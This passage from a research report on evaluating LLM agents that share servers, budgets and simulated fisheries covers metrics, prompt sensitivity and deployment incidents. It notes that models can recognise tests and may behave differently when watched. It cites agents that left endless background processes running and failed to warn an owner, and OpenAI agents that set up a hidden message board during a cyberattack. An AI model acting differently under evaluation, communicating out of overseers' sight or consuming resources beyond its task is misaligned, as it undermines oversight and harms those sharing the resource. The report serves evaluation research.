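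A high equality score doesn't show that a group shared well. In the original GovSim experiments, groups of Llama-3-70B agents emptied the resource in the first month of every run and still scored 91 percent on equality. GPT-4o, the most successful model, scored 94 percent.

### Measures for a crowded resource

For the server, an evaluation should count both idle hours and rejected jobs, since either count can be zero while the group scores poorly. When every agent submits all its jobs, the server is never idle, but it rejects eight jobs a round and the group earns 28 points. When the group submits six important jobs, the server rejects none, but ten hours are idle and the group earns 30 points. A planner earns 40 points, with no idle hours or rejected jobs.

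Both counts together can still fail to show a loss. If a group submitted four important and four routine jobs, the server would be full and reject nothing, but the group would again earn only 28. The evaluation therefore also has to record the value of the completed jobs.

If rejected agents can try again before a deadline, it is better to count the jobs that could have finished but never did, as Ezaki and colleagues did.

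### Measures for a resource that can be damaged

Agents can earn many points even when the pool is close to collapse, so an evaluation also needs to track the pool's survival, condition and recovery. Survival is the number of rounds before the pool is lost. Condition covers both the stock and the capacity K, because a pool can be full even after its capacity has shrunk. Recovery is how much of the pool returns after a loss, and how quickly.

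Some measures of overuse don't detect when a group's combined harvest is too large. Piatti and colleagues' formula counts an agent's harvest as overuse only if it exceeds the sustainable limit for the whole group, which is 50 tons when the lake is full. If five agents take 20 tons each, they empty the lake, but the formula records no overuse. Comparing the group's total with the limit would correct this.

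The same low use can be restraint in one version and waste in another. Suppose an accident after round 8 destroys half the pool and leaves 100 hours. One group runs only four important jobs a round, using 20 hours, until the pool is back above 200. This takes seven rounds, and the group then returns to eight jobs a round. It earns 500 points in the 16 rounds after the accident. A group that keeps running eight jobs a round earns more at first, but it empties the pool in the sixth round after the accident and earns only 225 points.

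If a group on the server used 20 hours a round for seven rounds and then 40 for the remaining nine, it would also earn 500 points. But it could have earned 640 by using all 40 hours every round, because leaving 140 hours unused did not make more available later.

Low use isn't always wise with the pool either. A group that starts with 200 hours and uses only 30 a round ends with 299, but it gives up 240 points from important jobs to gain about 50 points for the larger stock. An evaluation should therefore treat low use as useful restraint only when it lets the pool supply more later.

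Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues developed a way to score recovery. They compare an indicator, such as the number of apples, with a baseline from runs without shocks. If the shock comes at time t, the indicator then falls for a period f and recovers for a period g, the score is

(t + F × f + G × g) / (t + f + g)

where F and G describe the indicator relative to its baseline during the fall and the recovery. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues write them as totals over each period, but they have to be averages for a run that matches the baseline to score 1, as intended. In the example, with 200 hours as the baseline, the group that cuts its use scores 0.95 and the group that doesn't scores 0.40.

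Measured recovery also depends on the baseline. If a group that always leaves the pool nearly empty is compared with its own undisturbed runs, it could appear to recover well from almost any shock. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues avoided this problem by using one baseline for all their groups of people and LLM agents.

### Runs, seeds and planned comparisons

The unit of analysis should be the run. Eight agents make 192 decisions in 24 rounds, but these decisions aren't independent, because one agent's overuse affects every later choice by the others. Ten runs produce 80 individual totals. If totals within a run have a correlation of 0.5, these 80 estimate the average about as precisely as 18 independent totals would. The first round is an exception, since the agents haven't yet affected one another. It also offers the cleanest comparison between versions, because the histories haven't yet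 diverged.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran ten groups in each condition and used a permutation test. To compare two conditions, the test considers every way of dividing the 20 results into two sets of ten and asks how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. There are 184,756 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.000005. With five runs per condition it is 0.004, and with three it is 0.05, however large the effect. (These are one-sided tests, which look for a difference in one direction only.)

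A seed is a number that fixes the random events in a simulation. Using the same seeds in matching conditions gives each condition the same random events, which in the illustrative test would include the order of the lottery. Seeds usually don't fix the model's own randomness. Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna agents without a record of success chose the recovered server 27 percent of the time in one batch and 52 percent in another, with identical prompts. Researchers should therefore alternate between versions of the test while collecting data. If they ran all the budget tests one week and all the pool tests the next, they could mistake a change in the model for an effect of the resource.

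Results can also drift across repeated runs if the agents carry anything over from one run to the next. In its analysis of a contest with 51 unfamiliar test scenarios, *Beyond the high score* (2025) checked for a trend across up to 80 repeats of each scenario and found none. It then averaged the scores in blocks of five to reduce noise.

An evaluation needs a rule, set in advance, for handling failed responses. Ezaki and colleagues counted an invalid or refused answer as a decision to wait, and reported how often this happened. In the illustrative test, a refusal would look like restraint when the resource is the pool but would leave capacity idle when it is the server, so the same technical fault could produce an apparent difference between the two resources.

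With three versions, three levels of demand and many possible measures, some differences will appear by chance. Researchers can limit this by preregistering a few comparisons, which means publishing them before collecting data. In the illustrative test, the main comparison could be between the shares of routine jobs withheld in the first round with the server and with the pool. Others could compare groups to a single agent, or the three versions over the whole run. Ezaki and colleagues wrote down their analyses before each stage but didn't preregister them publicly.

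The main set of nine conditions, with ten runs each, would require 17,280 decisions per model. The single-agent control would add 2,160.

### Mixed groups and unfamiliar partners

Copies of one model can cooperate because they make decisions in similar ways, so an evaluation should also mix models. Two models can fill a group of eight in nine possible mixes, including the two single-model groups. Willis and colleagues tested every mix of collective and exploitative strategies and drew 200 random groups for each. A mixed test should report each model's points as well as the group's total, since one model may be gaining points because another takes less of the resource.

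An evaluation is harder when it includes partners the developers haven't seen before. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) scored trained agents in groups that included players they had never met in training. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that applied this idea to LLM agents. Contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers scored the agents on hidden ones. Copies of the tested agent formed the majority in "resident" scenarios, while in "visitor" scenarios a single copy joined a group with its own established behaviour.

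Partners have to give the tested agent an opportunity to cooperate. If seven partner programs always submit both jobs, the pool collapses by the sixth round even if the tested agent uses nothing, so we can learn little from its choices about whether it could sustain cooperation.

A more informative partner withholds its routine job until any agent submits one, then submits everything from then on. With seven such partners on the server, a visitor that always withholds its routine job earns 120 points, while one that submits both jobs from the start averages about 87. The partners' rule should stay hidden so that the visitor has to learn it from their behavior. The evaluation can also hold out some capacities, growth rates and stories to check that agents haven't just learned the right answer for one set of numbers.

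The partners' results matter too. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) proposes measuring whether the tested agents reduce the average reward of the other players, as a possible sign of how those agents would affect people. On the server, a visitor that submits its routine job only in the last round earns 121 points on average, slightly more than it would earn by cooperating throughout. Its seven partners together lose about 4 points, which the visitor's score doesn't show.

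## Do results from simulated resources hold for deployed agents?

Suppose a group of agents empties a simulated lake. To infer that deployed agents would use up a real budget or overload a real server, we need four assumptions:

- Deployed agents have similar incentives and respond to them in the same way.
- They have similar information about the resource and about one another.
- They run on similar models, in groups of similar size and make-up.
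- No outside institution, such as a scheduler, a price or an owner, changes the outcome.

Each assumption fails in some deployments, and the resulting errors don't all point in the same direction.

Simulated and deployed agents often have different incentives. In many experiments, agents are told to earn or harvest as much as they can. A deployed agent usually has a task to finish and pays nothing for the computing time it uses. It may overload a server without gaining anything, because its instructions don't mention the cost of computing time.

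### The same payoffs in different words

A simulation with the right payoffs may not predict how a deployed agent will behave, because an agent's choices can also depend on how the situation is described. Researchers can test this by changing the story and keeping the payoffs the same. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call two descriptions payoff-equivalent if they offer the same actions and payoffs under different names. They reconstructed results from charts in an earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting, but if both defect, both do worse than if both cooperate. GPT-4 never cooperated in 300 decisions when the prompt described a meeting between chief executives, but it cooperated 98.7 percent of the time when the prompt described friends looking for a compromise.

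Some newer models are just as sensitive as GPT-4 to changes in the prompt. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They varied the format of the agent's persona description, the language used to explain the game (neutral, moral or about risk), and the way the prompt presented earlier rounds. The table shows the largest change in cooperation that each variation caused, in percentage points.

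| Model | Persona format | Language of the game | Record of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75 | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 9 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Chance could explain the last two figures for Gemini and the last figure each for Claude and DeepSeek, but the persona effects are clear for all four models. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 percent of the time with a plain description of its persona and 23 percent with a more descriptive version of the same persona. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), which varies the same three things, reports that moral language raised cooperation most consistently.

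Testing one agent at a time doesn't reveal how much wording will matter in a group. Changing the persona format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against simple fixed programs, compared with 75 when it played against a copy of itself. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has no stock or capacity, so these numbers may not carry over to shared resources. But GovSim's three scenarios use the same arithmetic, and when Yuan and colleagues tested them with an ordinary reasoning prompt, the lake lasted much longer than the pasture or the river. With the prompt Yuan and colleagues designed, the lake lasted 99 percent of the run, the river 85 percent and the pasture 72 percent, so the river now outlasted the pasture. When Curvo and colleagues translated the fishery scenario into Japanese,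 DeepSeek-V3's groups still lasted all 12 months, but each agent caught 86 tons instead of 119. GPT-4o's groups lasted a month less and caught more. With so few runs, these differences may be noise.

Rewording a game doesn't always change models' behavior much. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recast their public goods game as a community project, Llama-3.3-70B's average contribution rose only from 18.7 to 18.8 tokens out of 20. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before, but still far less than Llama. The researchers ran the new version only once.

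Simulations that use familiar scenarios may make agents look more cooperative than they would be in deployment. Models are trained on a lot of text about overfishing, and Gupta and colleagues point out that they can learn simple cooperative strategies for standard games during training. When a deployed agent queries a database, nothing in the task resembles fishing in a shared lake.

The comparison between two conditions is therefore more likely to carry over to deployed agents than the level of cooperation in either. Yuan and colleagues' prompt helped in all three stories, although survival under each prompt varied widely between stories. An evaluation could check this for resource types by running each version with several stories that have the same payoffs, including one worded like an actual deployment. If agents overuse the pool more than the server in every story, the resource type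 is a more credible explanation than the wording.

### What deployed agents know

Agents in simulations usually know how large the resource is, how it recovers and how many others use it. Gupta and colleagues note that people in real settings rarely have such full information about their payoffs. A deployed agent may know only that its request to a server failed, and may not know that anyone else is using the server.

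Deployed agents also read different inputs, which can help or hurt depending on the resource. Yuan and colleagues gave eight targets to two copies of a model that could not communicate. In one version of the task, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, as with an indivisible slot. In the other, it counted only if both agents chose it at the same time. The table shows how often pairs with an ordinary reasoning prompt finished in time.

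| What the agents had to do | Both read the same list | One read it in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Choose different targets | 41% | 95% |
| Choose the same target | 97% | 0% |

Tests that give every agent an identical prompt may therefore exaggerate crowding on congestible resources. Agents sharing a regrowing stock need a common limit, and these tests may also make it look too easy to settle on one without talking.

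Software can also influence agents through defaults, such as a preset request size or number of retries. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes an experiment with people in which a default initially changed how much they took from a common pool. The effect faded over later rounds once the researchers removed the default. A simulation in which agents must enter a new amount every round leaves out this influence.

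### Copies, mixtures and larger groups

If every member of a group of copies of one model contributes a fair share, the model may be responding to the risk of a shared loss, or it may contribute that amount whatever the stakes. To distinguish these, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) varies the risk, pairs models with partners that follow fixed rules, and compares each model's choices with the best response. It also shows that when users copy whichever model earns most, the population affects which model spreads. In a population of just one group, the smallest contributor spread and group success fell, but in a larger population that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share spread instead, provided the risk was moderate or high.

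Most resource experiments use between four and twenty agents. Anthropic ran swarms of 10 to 80 agents that built a game in a shared codebase for 12 hours. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes merged into the main version fell steeply as the swarm grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 proposals respectively and closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 edited shared files and still got most of its changes merged. Testing the older models with only ten agents would not have shown how they performed with 80, and their results did not carry over to Sonnet 5.

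Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### When a model recognises a test

An agent that believes it is in a test may take less of a shared resource because it expects to be judged, or take everything because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Simulations can therefore underestimate or overestimate how much deployed agents would take.

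When asked, models can often distinguish evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The study did not measure whether models think about this unprompted or act on it. Its transcripts came from chats and coding work. A simulated resource scenario, such as five villagers sharing a lake whose fish stock doubles every month, would probably be easier to recognise as a test.

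Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they recognize a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 says the model has significant awareness of being evaluated, which it doesn't always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

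Realistic tasks can reduce models' suspicion that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares its test scenarios with records of staff at the UK's AI Security Institute using a coding agent. This helps separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. Some suspicion of the task may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. Tests of resource sharing have an advantage because waiting for a test machine or drawing on a token budget is ordinary work.

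### Load on real systems

Heavy automated use has put Wikipedia, a free resource, under strain. According to The Star's *How AI scraper bots are putting Wikipedia under strain* (2025), the bandwidth used to download images and other media from its servers had risen 50 percent since January 2024, mainly because of bots that collect material for AI. *Mining the commons* attributes 65 percent of the most resource-intensive traffic to the bots.

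A bot's request can use more computing resources than a human reader's. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says its network often answers human readers from a cache, a nearby store of page copies. Requests that the cache can't answer must go to the main data centres. Crawlers also visit the foundation's bug tracker and code review site, which it didn't build for such traffic.

Reading an article leaves it intact for everyone else, so the text isn't scarce, but the servers are congestible. The foundation has responded by devoting more resources to hosting, so part of the cost of crowding now falls on its budget, which is finite until new money arrives.

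However, these figures are of little use for understanding how LLM agents choose, because a crawler usually follows a program and schedule set by its company. The companies face a social dilemma, since each gains from its own copies while the foundation pays for the traffic. Putting a more cooperative model in charge of the crawler would not reduce the traffic if the company still fixed the number of pages to collect.

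Software maintainers face a similar imbalance when outsiders' agents send them bug reports and patches. Writing another report takes the sender almost no effort, but the maintainer still has to read it. One person reviewing twenty submissions a day would need seven weeks to review the 980 proposals that Anthropic's 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened in 12 hours. A maintainer's attention, like any human reviewer's, is congestible and may also be degradable.

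Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, provide closer evidence about agents themselves. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make agents fail in a live laboratory system, where the agents had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own machines. Three cases involved resources:

| What happened | Resource | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days | Tokens, finite if prepaid | A researcher asked for the exchange, and neither agent ended it |
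| Agents left background programs running with no stopping point | Processor time, congestible | A person made a routine request, and the agents chose this way to carry it out |
| An email server stopped working under large messages | Storage, finite until someone deletes files | A researcher sent the messages, and the agent didn't warn its owner |

The endless exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, or 0.06 percent of the 100 million in one of the overnight budgets that Paliskara and colleagues tested. The background programs are more worrying because they turned a brief request into a permanent load. One agent correctly listed the problems with running many such programs, but left the existing ones running and offered to build a larger version.

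None of the three cases was a contest over a shared stock. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work alone. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the cases show what can happen but not how often. They also show how easy it is to blame the wrong party. In an earlier incident, an owner shut down an agent that seemed stuck in a loop with another, and later learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

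### Do simulations exaggerate failure or understate it?

Simulations may exaggerate failure because they leave out protections that real resources have. In GovSim, nobody can refuse a catch or close the lake. A company can put its agents behind a scheduler, cap their spending and switch off any that misbehave. A software provider can limit how often each account sends requests, which might stop a flood like the one in Anthropic's job-queue test. Owners can also charge for access, as the Wikimedia Foundation has done in deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others.

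These institutions have drawbacks that a count of collapses would miss. For example, a limit may keep a server running while important jobs wait behind trivial ones. *Mining the commons* accepts that the Wikimedia deals can be read as recovering costs, but says they are uncomfortably close to enclosure, the fencing-off of a shared resource for private gain.

The opposite view is that simulations understate failure because real agents will be more numerous and faster, and will have no common operator. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. They argue that agents don't yet have the norms, fines and reputations that give people a reason to turn back. Making each agent well behaved may not help if those that hold back only leave more for the rest.

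Agents that share a system may also influence one another in ways their operators didn't plan. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that set up a hidden message board during a cyberattack and cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson warns that a single feature of a shared environment could make many agents fail together, and notes that developers' safety reports contain very few tests of groups of agents.

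The first view is more convincing for a budget or server inside one company, because the company can identify every agent and refuse any request. The second is stronger for public websites and open-source maintainers. They own their servers and set their own rules, but they don't control who sends them requests or reports, and those senders may be hard to identify and can return under new names. Technical limits also protect capacity better than quality. For example, a rate limit can stop a thousand reports from arriving in one hour, but it doesn't make the reports more useful.

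### Field data that would settle the question

Public incidents are poor evidence of how deployed agents usually behave, because people report failures and not ordinary days. Operators' logs would be better if they recorded refused requests as well as successful ones. Suppose a server can run 40 jobs an hour, agents submit 100, and a limit admits 40. A simulation without the limit would have wrongly predicted that the server overloads, but the 60 refusals would show that it was right about agents requesting more than the server can run. If refusals were rare even when capacity was scarce, the simulation would have been wrong about the agents' behavior too.

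Researchers could test whether the lack of a common operator worsens overuse by comparing resources that have the same capacity per agent but different numbers of operators. The second view predicts that overuse will rise with the number of operators. When a provider introduces a price or lowers a limit on a known date, researchers could also compare the change in use with that at a similar service whose rules stayed the same. They would need to measure the value of completed work, since a price could reduce traffic by driving away useful jobs.

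The logs would also have to include agents' instructions, their default settings and who started each process, so that researchers can distinguish the agents' choices from those of the people who deployed them. For example, agents have probably become more cooperative if they use less after learning that others are waiting, while their instructions and limits stay the same. A drop in traffic after a company changes its crawler's schedule reflects the company's choice rather than greater cooperation among agents.

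The most direct check would be to simulate one particular queue or budget that deployed agents use, publish the predictions, and compare them with what the agents do over the following months.
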